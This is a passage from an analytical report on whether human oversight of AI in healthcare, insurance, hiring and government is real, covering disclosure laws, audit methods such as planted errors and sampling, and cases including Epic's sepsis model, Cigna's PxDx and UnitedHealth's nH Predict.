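*Patients More Comfortable Than Doctors With AI-Driven Healthcare Decisions, Survey Finds* (Thompson, 2026) reports a similar gap in a West Health-Gallup survey of 5,330 adults. Of those surveyed, 56 per cent would be comfortable with AI making decisions about diagnosis or treatment if their doctor could override them, but only 9 per cent would be if no doctor reviewed them. Doctors underestimated how many patients would be comfortable with AI-driven decisions. Only 36 per cent thought that most of their own patients would be.

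Human review clearly matters to people, but neither poll measured how good it would have to be. Respondents probably imagined a doctor who checks carefully and catches mistakes. The pollsters didn't tell them that many reviewers miss most of the errors in what they review, or ask whether they would be reassured by the signature of a doctor who had only ten seconds to look. A hospital that uses such polls to justify having doctors sign off has to provide the kind of review that respondents had in mind.

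Survey results also depend on how the question is worded. Pew found 60 per cent of respondents uncomfortable with AI being used in their own care for tasks like diagnosis and treatment, while Gallup found 56 per cent comfortable when told that a doctor could override the AI.

People give up nothing by stating a preference in a survey, so their answers don't predict what they will do. In Alabama, 86 per cent of respondents wanted AI used on their images if it could find disease that would otherwise be missed. Most people who wanted a right to opt out therefore expected to use the AI, at least if it worked. The researchers didn't ask who would still opt out if doing so meant waiting another month. In January 2026, SSRS's *Among those who use AI, half of Americans rely on AI* found 42 per cent of adults open to AI as part of their care, down from 52 per cent in 2024. Yet half of those who use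 AI rely on it for important health decisions.

Patients differ on whether they want to know that AI was used in their diagnosis. In interviews for *Patients’ and Physicians’ Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis*, one man said he wouldn't ask a plumber which tools he used. Another wanted to know so that he could judge how much of the opinion was the doctor's own. Radiologists also disagree. Of the 18 interviewed for *From resistance to reliance*, ten thought patients should know about the AI and be able to consent to its use, while five saw no need for disclosure if a radiologist had reviewed the result.

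### What current rules give people

No single US federal law requires broad disclosure of AI in health care (Knutsson, *AI disclosure in healthcare*), so the rules depend on the state. Under California's AB 3030, in force since January 2025, a hospital, clinic or doctor's office that uses generative AI to write or speak to a patient about clinical matters must say so and explain how to reach a person. It needn't do either if a licensed provider has read and reviewed the message. The law doesn't cover the chemotherapy tool, because its output goes to the oncologist rather than the patient.

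AB 3030's exemption, like the FDA's exemption for decision support, relies on human review, but it is stricter in one respect because somebody must actually have read the message. If a doctor approved 200 AI-written messages without opening them, her hospital would still have to label them. But a patient who received one without a label could not tell that the doctor hadn't read it.

Two Texas laws require disclosure to patients. SB 1188, in force since September 2025, applies to practitioners who use AI for diagnostic purposes, which include recommending treatment from a patient's record. They must review the records that AI creates and tell their patients that they use AI. The law covers the oncologist even if she checks everything the tool proposes. HB 149, in force since January 2026, requires providers who use AI in connection with care to disclose it by the day the service begins, or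 as soon as reasonably possible in an emergency. Providers must say that the patient is interacting with an AI system, so it is less clear how the duty applies to software that only the doctor sees.

After a decision, Article 86 of the EU's AI Act lets people ask the deployer for a clear explanation of the AI's role and the main elements of the decision. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights, and the AI's use must be one that the Act lists as high-risk, such as public benefits, credit or emergency triage. Article 86 doesn't cover AI that is high-risk because it is part of a medical device, so a woman refused a benefit could demand an explanation, but the man with bowel cancer could not. It is also uncertain how useful Article 86 will be until the postponed duties on the listed systems apply.

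Patients don't gain much from the rest of EU law either. *Regulating algorithmic care in the European Union* observes that the AI Act gives individuals few new rights, although they can complain about breaches. *A health-conformant reading of the GDPR's right* finds no explicit right in EU or Council of Europe law for patients to refuse automated medical decisions as such, so they have to rely on the general rule in GDPR Article 22.

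Lawyers face stricter guidance on consent, though it is only advisory because each state sets its own rules for lawyers. The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512 (2024) tells them to get a client's informed consent before entering information about the case into a generative AI tool that learns from its inputs, because the tool might reveal that information to others. A standard sentence in the engagement letter isn't enough. Under the opinion, lawyers must also tell clients about their use of AI if clients ask, or if its output will influence a significant decision in the case.

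| Rule | What the person gets | Can they refuse the AI? |
|---|---|---|
| California AB 3030 | A label on messages that no licensed provider reviewed, and a way to reach a human | No |
| Texas SB 1188 | Disclosure by the practitioner | No |
| Texas HB 149 | Disclosure by the start of care | No |
| AI Act, Article 86 | An explanation afterwards, for listed uses | No |
| ABA Opinion 512 | A request for consent before confidential information goes into some tools | Yes, for that information |

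The consent rule in Opinion 512 is meant to protect confidentiality, not to guard against wrong advice. *Patient Refusal of LLM-Assisted Care* also treats the transfer of records to an outside company as a strong reason for patients to object. Hospitals could therefore follow the lawyers' rule and ask for consent before sending records out, without letting patients veto every calculation.

The American rules may change. KFF's *Regulation of AI in Prior Authorization and Claims Review* (2026) reports that the Trump administration wants a federal framework that would override many state AI laws, possibly including consumer protections in health insurance. KFF's *Rules Governing Human Oversight of AI in Health Care* considers a broad override less likely after Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027.

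### Notices that nobody reads

All these rules depend on people reading what they receive. Patients already sign forms about billing, privacy and insurance before they see a doctor. According to Bioethics Today's *Disclosure as Absolution in Medicine*, these forms have become so long and complex that patients rarely read or understand them. A hospital that adds a sentence about AI to the forms may comply with a disclosure law without informing its patients.

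Giving notice every time AI is used has the opposite problem. As AI spreads into scheduling, notes and test results, a patient might get five notices in one visit. By the fifth, he may not distinguish the tool that booked his appointment from the one that proposed his chemotherapy.

*Reducing misdiagnosis in AI-driven medical diagnostics* proposes a compromise that takes 60 to 90 seconds per patient. The patient hears one sentence about the AI and the responsible human, then gets a plain-language summary of the tool's purpose and limits, with a link to more information. The clinician asks him to repeat the main points in his own words and offers a human-only alternative, which he can choose without penalty. For a doctor with 20 patients a day, this takes 20 to 30 minutes. The oncologist might have to take that time from the minutes she needs to check the kidney test.

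The burden is a good reason to disclose less often and to make each notice more useful. The man can't check or correct anything in "We use AI to support your care." "The software based your dose on a kidney test from last March" takes no longer to say, and he might reply that he had another test last week.

### When there is no other service

A patient who must accept the AI or go without care doesn't have much of a choice. Bioethics Today makes this complaint about admission forms in general, comparing them to contracts that one side writes and the other can only sign. *Reducing misdiagnosis in AI-driven medical diagnostics* adds that AI may be the only diagnostic tool available in some places. In Price's example of a town without an ophthalmologist, a person who refuses the eye-screening software gets no eye screening.

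Patients in a large city may also have no real way to opt out. *Institutional Approval Is Not Public Authorization* says an opt-out is real only if patients know about the AI and can reach a service without it, with no unreasonable disadvantage in cost, waiting time, quality or access. They should also be able to change their minds. Few hospitals could promise all of this for every tool. A service without AI needs staff who can still do the work unaided, and they may be losing that skill, although treating patients who opt out would give them some practice.

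Where no alternative is feasible, the paper recommends that the hospital say so openly, explain why it uses AI anyway, and make up for the lack of an alternative with stronger safeguards, easier ways to challenge a result and more frequent review. This is more honest than relying on a consent form. Knowing about the AI still helps the patient, because she can ask for a second opinion or complain, but the hospital shouldn't treat her signature as agreement or as a reason to check the tool less carefully.

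### Does a hospital's approval speak for the public?

Individual consent can't settle some questions, even when people are free to refuse. Suppose a hospital uses software to rank referrals by urgency. A woman with back pain can refuse to let it assess her, but the software has still ranked everyone else in her queue. How long she waits depends on what the hospital counts as urgent, and she had no say in that.

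*Institutional Approval Is Not Public Authorization* calls such a choice an "unclaimed decision" when nobody takes responsibility for justifying it to the public. A regulator may have cleared the software and a hospital committee may have approved it without either asking patients whether pain should count for less than the risk of death. The paper therefore distinguishes three things a patient can have separately: exit, voice (influence over how the hospital uses the tool) and contestability (the power to have a particular decision reconsidered).

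England's care.data programme planned to bring together patients' records from general practices. Analysts later criticised it for engaging and informing the public poorly, and the government closed it in 2016. The Royal Free hospital trust in London raised similar concerns about transparency and accountability when it shared patient records with the AI company DeepMind. The organisers in both cases could point to a public benefit, but people objected partly because nobody had asked them.

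The paper sets three minimum conditions for any consequential tool. People must be able to find out that the hospital uses it. Those affected must have a say before the hospital decides the tool's purpose and rules. And a named person or body outside the team that runs it must be able to trigger a formal review. For high-impact tools that patients can't avoid, representatives of those affected should be able to demand reconsideration or pause the tool. A small clinic could do much of this with an existing patient panel, a page on its website and its safety lead.

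Hospitals have never asked the public to approve each laboratory analyser or prescribing guideline, so it may seem odd to require public approval for software. The case for requiring it is most convincing where a tool distributes something scarce, such as appointments or intensive care beds, because one patient's gain is then another's loss. The case is weaker for the chemotherapy tool, which mainly affects a patient who can discuss the regimen with his doctor and refuse it.

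Public involvement may also produce conclusions its supporters don't expect. The paper cites two five-day British citizens' juries, each with 18 members. The jurors preferred accurate AI to explainable AI in the health care scenarios they considered. The paper concedes that its framework is untested, and that consultation could delay useful tools and favour large organisations with the staff to run it.

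## How can an audit show whether oversight is real?

Patients who want a human to review AI output can't see whether anyone does, and neither can the committee that approved the tool. An auditor can find out, provided the hospital keeps the right records and tests its reviewers as well as its software.

### The record of one decision

Suppose an auditor wants to know how carefully the oncologist checked the order that gave the man with bowel cancer his overdose. To reconstruct that decision, the auditor needs:

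- the input, meaning the patient data that the tool used, with the date of the kidney test;
- the system version, including any settings the hospital had changed;
- the recommendation, with any warning or confidence figure;
- what the oncologist saw, since the date may have been in the database but not on her screen;
- the time she spent, and which parts of the record she opened;
- her action, whether she accepted, changed, rejected or held the order;
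- her reason, at least if she overrode the tool or the case was high-risk.

Many institutions seem to keep much less detailed records. Knight's *Where the human-AI workflow in health care breaks down* describes health insurers whose software may produce thousands of recommendations a day. Reviewers concentrate on the complex cases, scan the rest for irregularities and approve the batch, and the system stores a name and a timestamp. These prove only that someone using that account clicked at that moment. The entry would look the same whether the reviewer had studied the file for ten minutes or never opened it.

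Knight adds that few insurers can recreate the data and rules behind an old decision. When a member challenges a refusal from March, most can show only what the system contains today. CureIS Healthcare, a vendor to health plans, produced the article, so its account of the industry needs independent support. But the cancer case shows why old data matters. The patient's record now contains the test that revealed his failing kidneys. If the laboratory filed that result an hour after the oncologist signed, she could not have seen it, but an auditor who saw only the current record would blame her for missing it.

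The EU AI Act's duty to keep logs for at least six months doesn't guarantee that an audit can show whether oversight was real, because even a complete log can omit what was on the screen. Harm from a treatment can also come to light after six months, when the logs may have been deleted. But a hospital that records every click is monitoring its staff closely, and doctors who must give a reason each time may soon paste in the same sentence.

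### Four measures and how they mislead

With enough of these records, an auditor can compute several measures of the reviewers' work. Each has an innocent explanation and a worrying one:

| What the auditor finds | Innocent explanation | Worrying explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers rarely override the tool | The tool is rarely wrong | They accept whatever they see |
| Reviews take a long time | Reviewers study the record | The record stays open while they do something else |
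| Two reviewers usually agree | Both reach the right answer | Both follow the same recommendation |
| Patients do well after overrides | Reviewers reject bad advice | These patients would have done well anyway |

The override rate is the easiest to compute and probably the easiest to misread. Here are two invented hospitals, each with 1,000 recommendations:

| | Hospital A | Hospital B |
|---|---|---|
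| Wrong recommendations | 10 | 100 |
| Errors the reviewers correct | 10 | 10 |
| Errors they miss | 0 | 90 |
| Correct recommendations they spoil | 10 | 10 |
| Override rate | 2% | 2% |
| Errors after review | 10 | 100 |

An auditor can't tell from the override rate alone whether reviewers are catching the tool's errors. A hospital with an excellent tool and attentive reviewers could have the same override rate as one with a poor tool and reviewers who miss nine errors in ten. A change in the rate may be more informative. If overrides drop from 10 to 2 per cent just after a hospital doubles its reviewers' caseload, and nobody has updated the tool, the reviewers have probably stopped checking.

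Auditors can use review time to identify bad reviews more reliably than to confirm good ones. Nobody can read a cancer patient's record in two seconds, so an auditor can conclude that a two-second approval involved no real check. A record that stayed open for ten minutes is much weaker evidence that the reviewer did check it. Once reviewers know that the hospital measures their time, some will leave the record open for longer.

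Outcomes after overrides are hard to interpret because the auditor sees only the outcome of the treatment the patient received. If the oncologist lowers a dose and the patient recovers, the patient might also have recovered on the full dose. Doctors may also override more often for very sick patients, who do worse whatever the doctor decides.

### Planted errors and blind re-review

To tell the two hospitals apart, the auditor needs cases with known right answers. A hospital can create them by adding fictitious patients to the oncologists' normal queue, some with a deliberate mistake in the draft order, such as a full dose for someone with failing kidneys. Airports test screeners in a similar way, using software that inserts images of weapons into X-rays of real bags. Hospital A's oncologists should catch nearly all the planted errors, and Hospital B's about one in ten.

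The hospital should also plant orders that are unusual but correct, because a reviewer who rejected everything would catch every planted error. In the formula for review, the planted errors give an estimate of *d*, the share of errors that reviewers correct, and the correct orders give an estimate of *f*, the share of good advice that they spoil. The pharmacy's software must automatically block every planted order in case an oncologist signs one. Staff should know that the hospital runs these tests, but not which patients are fictitious.

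The result applies only to the kinds of error that the hospital planted. An oncologist who notices wrong doses may still miss a drug that the tool should have suggested. Planting many errors may also make reviewers more alert than usual, as frequent targets did in Wolfe's visual-search experiment, but planting few makes the estimate imprecise. If an oncologist catches 14 out of 20 planted errors, her true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 46 to 88 per cent.

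Blind re-review uses real patients instead. A second oncologist gets the record as it stood at the time, without the tool's recommendation or her colleague's decision, and writes down what she would order. If she could see the recommendation, she might accept the same mistake. Suppose she re-reviews 50 of the 980 orders that reviewers accepted at each hospital. If she recognises every error, she will find none at Hospital A and should find four or five at Hospital B, where the chance of finding none is below 1 per cent.

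Federal rules already require American laboratories to make a similar check on cervical smears, by re-examining at least 10 per cent of the cases their technologists read as negative. This can reveal missed disease that a review of positive cases would not.

Two good oncologists may reasonably choose different regimens, so not every disagreement is an error. At Penda Health, physicians who rated the same records agreed only moderately on which contained mistakes. A third doctor can judge the disagreements without knowing who chose which regimen. Re-review also can't reveal a problem that is missing from the record, such as a heart problem described in a letter that never reached the hospital.

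### How many cases to check

Re-reviewing every case would double the work, so hospitals take a sample. Suppose *k* harmful errors have got past the reviewers, and the auditor checks a random share *s* of all cases. Each error has a chance of 1 − *s* of staying out of the sample. All of them stay out with a probability of about (1 − *s*)^*k*, so the chance of seeing at least one is about:

1 − (1 − *s*)^*k*

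| Harmful errors | 5% sample | 10% sample | 20% sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 10% | 20% |
| 3 | 14% | 27% | 49% |
| 10 | 40% | 65% | 89% |
| 50 | 92% | 99% | Nearly 100% |

If a set of cases contains ten harmful errors, an auditor who checks one case in twenty will more likely than not miss them all. A 10 per cent sample, the EDPS's example, still misses all ten about a third of the time. Sampling is therefore good at finding recurring faults but poor at finding a rare disaster. Regulators who relax review in stages, as Utah does, have to allow for this.

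These figures assume that the auditor recognises every error in the sample. If the auditor recognises only half of them, a 10 per cent sample is as effective as a 5 per cent sample checked perfectly, and the chance of noticing at least one of the ten errors drops from 65 to 40 per cent.

Hospitals can improve the odds of finding errors by sampling more heavily where they expect them. If all ten errors involve patients with failing kidneys, an auditor who checks half of those patients' orders will almost certainly see at least one error. The hospital should still check some of the other orders at random, because its expectations may be wrong.

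If an audit finds no failures in *n* randomly chosen cases, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, which is the upper 95 per cent bound given by the rule of three. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance that all *n* cases are clean is (1 − *p*)^*n*, which falls to 5 per cent when *p* is roughly 3/*n* and is lower still for higher failure rates.

If an auditor finds nothing wrong in 300 orders, the failure rate could still be as high as 1 per cent, or 100 bad orders a year in a hospital that handles 10,000. To lower that limit to one in 1,000, the auditor needs about 3,000 orders with no errors. Similarly, an oncologist who catches all 30 planted errors might still miss up to about a tenth of such errors. After a major software update, the hospital has to start counting again, because the earlier cases tested a different system.

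### Independent validation in banks

None of this helps if the auditor has a reason to want a good result, or if nobody has to act on a bad one. Banks have tried to deal with both problems when checking their models, such as those that estimate whether a borrower will repay. From 2011 until April 2026, their main American guidance was a letter known as SR 11-7. Three federal regulators then replaced it with the guidance in the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026).

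The new guidance keeps the idea of "effective challenge", which means critical analysis by people with enough expertise to find a model's faults, enough independence to stay objective, and enough standing in the bank to get the model changed. Validators examine whether the model's design makes sense and compare its outputs with actual outcomes, normally before the bank first uses the model. The bank then keeps monitoring the model's performance. Internal auditors check whether the validation was rigorous, generally without repeating it.

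A hospital could divide the work similarly. One team would validate the chemotherapy tool and test the oncologists who review its orders. Internal auditors would then check that the tests were sound and that somebody had acted on the results. *Clinically Aligned AI Governance* (Divakaran, 2026) also gives internal audit this kind of role in hospitals, but the proposal is conceptual and no hospital has tested it as a whole.

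The bank guidance has little legal force. The regulators say they won't criticise a bank merely for not complying, although they may still act if poor control of its models leads to unsafe practices or breaches of the law. They expect the guidance to matter most for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The guidance excludes generative AI and agentic AI (systems that carry out tasks with some independence), so it covers a bank's credit-scoring model but not a chatbot that drafts lending recommendations. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from one of the three regulators, announced that the regulators planned to ask for information on banks' use of AI, including these newer kinds.

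To find out whether loan officers catch a credit model's mistakes, a bank would have to test the officers separately, with planted errors or blind re-review. Even a thorough validation of the model doesn't show whether they do. The Federal Reserve's guidance covers part of the problem in its warning that an accurate model can still carry high risk if people misuse it.

### Guidance for hospitals, and its cost

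The Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, published *Guidance on The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare* in September 2025 with the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), whose members include health care organisations and technology companies. Its seven elements include a governance structure, continuing quality monitoring and confidential reporting of safety incidents to an independent body. Under the guidance, hospitals should ask developers how they tested a tool and whether they will validate it on patients like the hospital's own. After launch, hospitals should check tools that inform or drive clinical decisions more often than those that only help with paperwork.

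The guidance lists several monitoring tasks, such as comparing a tool's outputs with known values and keeping its data up to date. These tasks are useful checks on the software, but none specifically measures how many of its errors clinicians catch. A hospital could do all of them and still not know whether it resembled Hospital A or Hospital B.

The Joint Commission has since launched a voluntary certification. According to the trade magazine 24x7, it covers how a hospital governs and monitors AI and doesn't certify any product. The certificate therefore doesn't prove to a patient that the chemotherapy tool is accurate.

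I. Glenn Cohen thinks the guidance is a good start but too expensive for many hospitals to follow. In the Harvard Gazette's *AI is speeding into healthcare. Who should regulate it?*, he says people at major hospital systems have told him it can cost $300,000 to $500,000 to vet a complex new algorithm and the way a hospital uses it. Most American hospitals are small community hospitals, and Cohen worries that patients will get useful AI only if they live near a large academic centre.

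Cohen also considers it wasteful for hospitals to repeat the same evaluation without sharing what they learn. The Biden administration favoured "assurance labs", private organisations that would vet algorithms for many hospitals under agreed standards, but the Trump administration has signalled that it dislikes the approach. Shared testing could cut the cost of finding out how accurate a tool is. Hospitals would still need local tests, because their oncologists may have different screens and caseloads. A small hospital can't afford a half-million-dollar evaluation, but it could probably plant a few dozen errors and do a monthly re-review of accepted orders.

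### Checking continuously

A tool that passes its first test can get worse without anyone changing its code. Al-Horani and Tadesse (2026), in *Continuous assurance for AI-driven clinical decision support systems*, distinguish two main causes. In data drift, the inputs change, as when a laboratory buys a new instrument that gives slightly different kidney results. In concept drift, the relationship between the inputs and the outcome changes, as might happen when a new drug lets frail patients survive a treatment that used to kill them.

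Al-Horani and Tadesse want hospitals to track such changes continuously and respond at set thresholds. One of their measures, the population stability index, compares the current mix of inputs with the original one. They propose that a hospital investigate when the index exceeds 0.1 and retrain the model when it exceeds 0.2. The hospital would also have to carry out a review if the model's ability to distinguish patients with a condition from those without it fell by more than 5 per cent. Alerts would be yellow (investigate), orange (recalibrate) or red (return to the previous version). People would assess the clinical effects before deciding what to do.

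These thresholds are proposals rather than figures derived from a trial, and Al-Horani and Tadesse say each institution must adjust them to its patients and risk tolerance. A hospital could apply the same idea to its reviewers by repeating the planted-error test every few months, since their attention can drift too.

Measures of drift compare a system with its own past, so they can miss a fault that was there from the start. If the chemotherapy tool has always accepted old kidney results, its figures may stay steady, and only a test against an independent standard would show that they were never good enough.

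### The Epic sepsis model

The best-known such test examined a model for predicting sepsis. Epic Systems, a large American supplier of electronic health records, released the model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) checked it against 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital. The model missed 1,709 of the 2,552 sepsis cases, or 67 per cent. It still produced alerts in 18 per cent of all stays, mostly for patients who didn't have sepsis.

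A common measure of such models is how often they give a patient with the condition a higher score than a patient without it. Guessing would achieve 50 per cent. Epic had reported 76 to 83 per cent, while the Michigan researchers found 63. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explains in Malcom's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics. The model therefore learned to predict sepsis that doctors had already recognised, whereas hospitals most needed help with the cases that doctors miss. Jercich notes in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that Epic disputed the study. Singh said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong and that the two sides had defined sepsis differently.

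An audit of the alerts alone would have found the false alarms but none of the 1,709 missed cases, because those cases triggered no alert. To find them, an auditor has to sample patients the software did not flag.

Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022, which hospitals can adjust to their own patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital encounters in four American health systems. It ranked patients correctly 82 to 92 per cent of the time, compared with 65 to 84 per cent for the original, and did better at every site.

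The new model still needs local testing. To catch 60 per cent of sepsis cases, one health system had to set the alert threshold at a score of 14 and another at 37, so a hospital that copied its neighbour's threshold could miss many more patients or get far too many alerts. Even with local thresholds, only 13 to 26 per cent of the patients flagged had sepsis. The results also depend on how performance is measured. Michigan's figure was 82 per cent when the researchers judged whole hospital stays, but 72 per cent when they judged each prediction separately.

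Not every hospital switched to the second version after the 2021 findings. In August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using it, according to Epic, and more than 100 organisations still used the first. TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance* reports on a later meta-analysis in which the sepsis model averaged 65 per cent, below the range Epic had claimed. Epic replied that most of the studies had tested its first-generation models.

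### New York's hiring-algorithm law

Auditors can also be too easily satisfied. Since July 2023 New York City has enforced Local Law 144, which covers employers who use automated tools to help choose whom to hire or promote. These employers must have an independent auditor test the tool for bias every year, and they must publish a summary and notify candidates. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called enforcement of the law by the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection "ineffective".

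DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) describes how the Comptroller's staff re-examined the published bias audits of 32 companies that the department had already reviewed. They found at least 17 potential problems, while the department had found one. They also called the city's 311 helpline with questions about hiring tools, and 75 per cent of the calls never reached the department. The department relied on complaints to find violations, so a small number of complaints was not evidence that employers were obeying the law.

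The two tests closely resemble ones a hospital could run on its oncologists. The second look at the 32 companies was a re-review, and the test calls worked like planted errors because the callers knew where each call should have gone. Neither test required access to the hiring software. Some of the 17 potential violations might turn out to be harmless.

According to DLA Piper, the department hadn't used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office when it judged possible violations. The department accepted most of the recommendations and promised to train staff, fix the routing of complaints and, where appropriate, interview employers and have them demonstrate their tools.

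Demonstrations may help with a weakness in the law. Under the department's rules, the law covers a tool only if the employer relies on it alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a human judgment. An employer who says its recruiters make up their own minds can therefore conclude that the law doesn't apply. To check this, an inspector has to find out how much the recruiters really depend on the tool's score, and employers don't have to publish that information.

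Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (September 2026) reported that the Comptroller had also criticised how the city oversees its own AI. The city relies on its agencies to report which tools they use. It replied that its latest annual report listed a record number of tools, but an auditor who samples from that list can't pick a tool that an agency left out.

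## What happens when systems propose faster than people can review?

A reviewer who must approve every recommendation before it takes effect has to keep up with the software, whereas an auditor can choose how many cases to examine. Suppose a system makes 10,000 recommendations a day and a proper review takes five minutes. Reviewing them all would take 50,000 minutes, or a full eight-hour shift for about 104 reviewers. If breaks and meetings leave each reviewer six hours for cases, the institution needs 139. Ten reviewers working all eight hours without a break would have about 29 seconds per case.

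The institution has four options:

1. Hire more reviewers.
2. Slow the system down. Ten reviewers who take five minutes per case can handle 960 a day. If the other 9,040 go into a queue, one day's surplus takes more than nine days to clear, and every day adds another.
3. Review fewer cases, and let the software's recommendation stand in the rest.
4. Review less well.

The first three responses require an institution to spend money, accept delays or admit that some cases go unreviewed. The fourth can happen without anyone deciding on it, because reviewers speed up as the queue grows while the official procedure stays the same.

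American health insurers process more than 5 billion payment claims a year, according to Knight. Spending five minutes on each would require about 230,000 full-time reviewers. Insurers therefore have to choose which claims people read, although some state laws now require a doctor to review each refusal made on medical grounds.

### Cigna and the 1.2-second review

In 2023 the news organisation ProPublica, working with The Capitol Forum, reported that doctors at the insurer Cigna had denied more than 300,000 payment requests in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Software called PxDx compared the procedure on each claim with a list of the diagnoses for which Cigna accepted it. If the two didn't match, the claim went into a batch for a doctor to sign. "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time," one former Cigna doctor said. PxDx is much simpler than most systems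 that advise on decisions, but it too can propose denials faster than a doctor can properly review them.

Signing off on 300,000 denials takes 100 hours at 1.2 seconds each, but would take 25,000 hours at five minutes each. That is roughly 75 doctors working full time for the two months, and Cigna would probably never have hired them. According to former executives, an ordinary denial could cost a few hundred dollars to process because a nurse and then a doctor handled it, so paying small claims was cheaper. Instant sign-off made refusing them worthwhile. In 2014 Cigna considered adding a nerve-damage test, which it was then paying for in every case, to the claims it denied this way. Its staff estimated that the change would turn down more than 17,800 claims a year and save about $2.4 million, and Cigna went ahead.

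Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said it had created the system to speed up payment for routine screenings, and disputed that its doctors rejected claims without examining them. It also said the reviews happen after treatment, so nobody is denied care. Alan Muney, the former executive whose team built the system, said it identified claims that Cigna had a right to refuse.

Nobody has published the share of these denials that were wrong, and it can't be worked out from appeals because Cigna expected only 5 per cent of patients to appeal. Nick van Terheyden, a physician, appealed after Cigna refused to cover his $350 vitamin D test. A second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because his records showed no earlier deficiency, though one would have been hard to document without a test. An outside reviewer ruled in his favour seven months after the test.

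Patients have sued Cigna in California. Bloomberg Government's *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court's Go-Ahead* (2025) reports that a federal judge let part of the case proceed in March 2025 but dismissed the claims for denied benefits, while allowing the patients to amend them. By August 2026, Cigna had produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents and both sides were still questioning witnesses. In a *Joint Stipulation* (2026), they asked the court to extend several deadlines in a schedule that had set the trial for November 2027. A second class action over PxDx is under way in Connecticut.

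### UnitedHealth's nH Predict

Even with plenty of time, a reviewer can have little freedom to depart from a system's recommendation. UnitedHealth's nH Predict estimates how long a patient will need care in a nursing facility after leaving hospital. In 2023 patients and their families sued UnitedHealth and its subsidiary naviHealth, alleging that the companies used the tool in place of doctors to cut off coverage.

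InsuranceNewsNet's *Judge gives UnitedHealth until April 29 to hand over AI claim denial* repeats a claim by the health news site STAT that managers told clinical staff to keep stays within 1 per cent of the length the tool projected. For a projected stay of 20 days, the margin is less than five hours. Staff with such a target would have almost no room to disagree with the tool, even if they could study each file for an hour. UnitedHealth says it uses the tool only as "a guide" and denies that the tool makes coverage decisions.

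The complaint alleges that very few patients appeal, but that those who do win more than nine times in ten. Patients who appeal may have the strongest cases, so this isn't the error rate for all denials. A Senate investigation found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled after the company began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. That fits the families' account, but UnitedHealth may have changed other policies at the same time.

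The surviving claims are for breach of contract and of the duty of good faith that comes with a contract. They depend on whether UnitedHealth kept its written promise that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions. In the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026), a magistrate judge ordered the company to hand over documents about the tool's purpose, the incentives of the staff who used it, and the work of its internal AI Review Board, but not the source code. An auditor checking whether staff were free to disagree with the tool would ask for much the same material.

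No court has ruled on whether nH Predict made the decisions. The same court's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) gives the plaintiffs until 31 December 2026 to ask for permission to sue on behalf of everyone affected, and the case should be ready for trial around 6 December 2027. UnitedHealth wants to add a defence based on the filed-rate doctrine, which limits lawsuits over prices that a regulator has approved. In August, the plaintiffs opposed that request in *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026), arguing that it came more than a year late.

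### Medicare's WISeR programme and Michigan's fraud system

Traditional Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for people over 65, has rarely required prior authorisation. In January 2026 the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs the programme, began a six-year trial called WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction) in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. Private companies use AI to help screen requests for selected services, such as skin substitutes and knee arthroscopy for arthritis. CMS requires a licensed clinician to make any decision not to pay.

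CMS also pays the companies a share of the spending they prevent, adjusted for quality. If a clinician spends five extra minutes finding a good reason to approve a request, her employer pays for that time and loses its share of the saving. Requiring her to hold a licence doesn't remove the company's incentive to refuse. CMS could test for the incentive's effects by publishing how long clinicians spend on refusals and how many of those refusals an independent doctor would reverse.

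Michigan's MIDAS system, mentioned earlier, shows what can happen when nobody reviews the cases at all. In *Michigan's MiDAS Unemployment System* (2018), the journalist Robert Charette reported figures from a wider state review:

| Who made the fraud finding | Cases reviewed | Wrong findings |
|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Software with some human involvement | 22,589 | 44% |

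The gap still doesn't measure how much the staff contributed, since they might have handled cases with clearer evidence, and "some involvement" could mean anything from investigating a case to clicking a button. Michigan wrongly accused thousands of people even when staff were involved.

Much of the harm came from the software's default, which treated an unanswered questionnaire as support for a fraud finding. With the opposite default, some fraud would have gone undetected when staff were short, but innocent people wouldn't have lost money. Before an institution switches on a system whose output it can't fully review, it should decide what happens to the cases nobody reviews.

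The same shortage of time may affect decisions about whom to kill. In April 2024 the Guardian and +972 Magazine published six Israeli intelligence officers' accounts of Lavender, software that identified suspected militants in Gaza as potential targets. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target and added nothing beyond a stamp of approval. The Israeli military replied that its systems are only tools for analysts, who must independently verify that a target meets the legal and military criteria. Outsiders can't tell which account is right without records of what the analysts saw and did.

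### What happened to review when programmers' output tripled

Insurers don't publish data on their reviewers, but a software company has let researchers see its records. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) follows 802 developers there from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer told them to use AI to double their output, measured in pull requests. These are proposed code changes that a colleague normally checks before the company adopts them. By the end of the study period, AI had written about 90 per cent of them.

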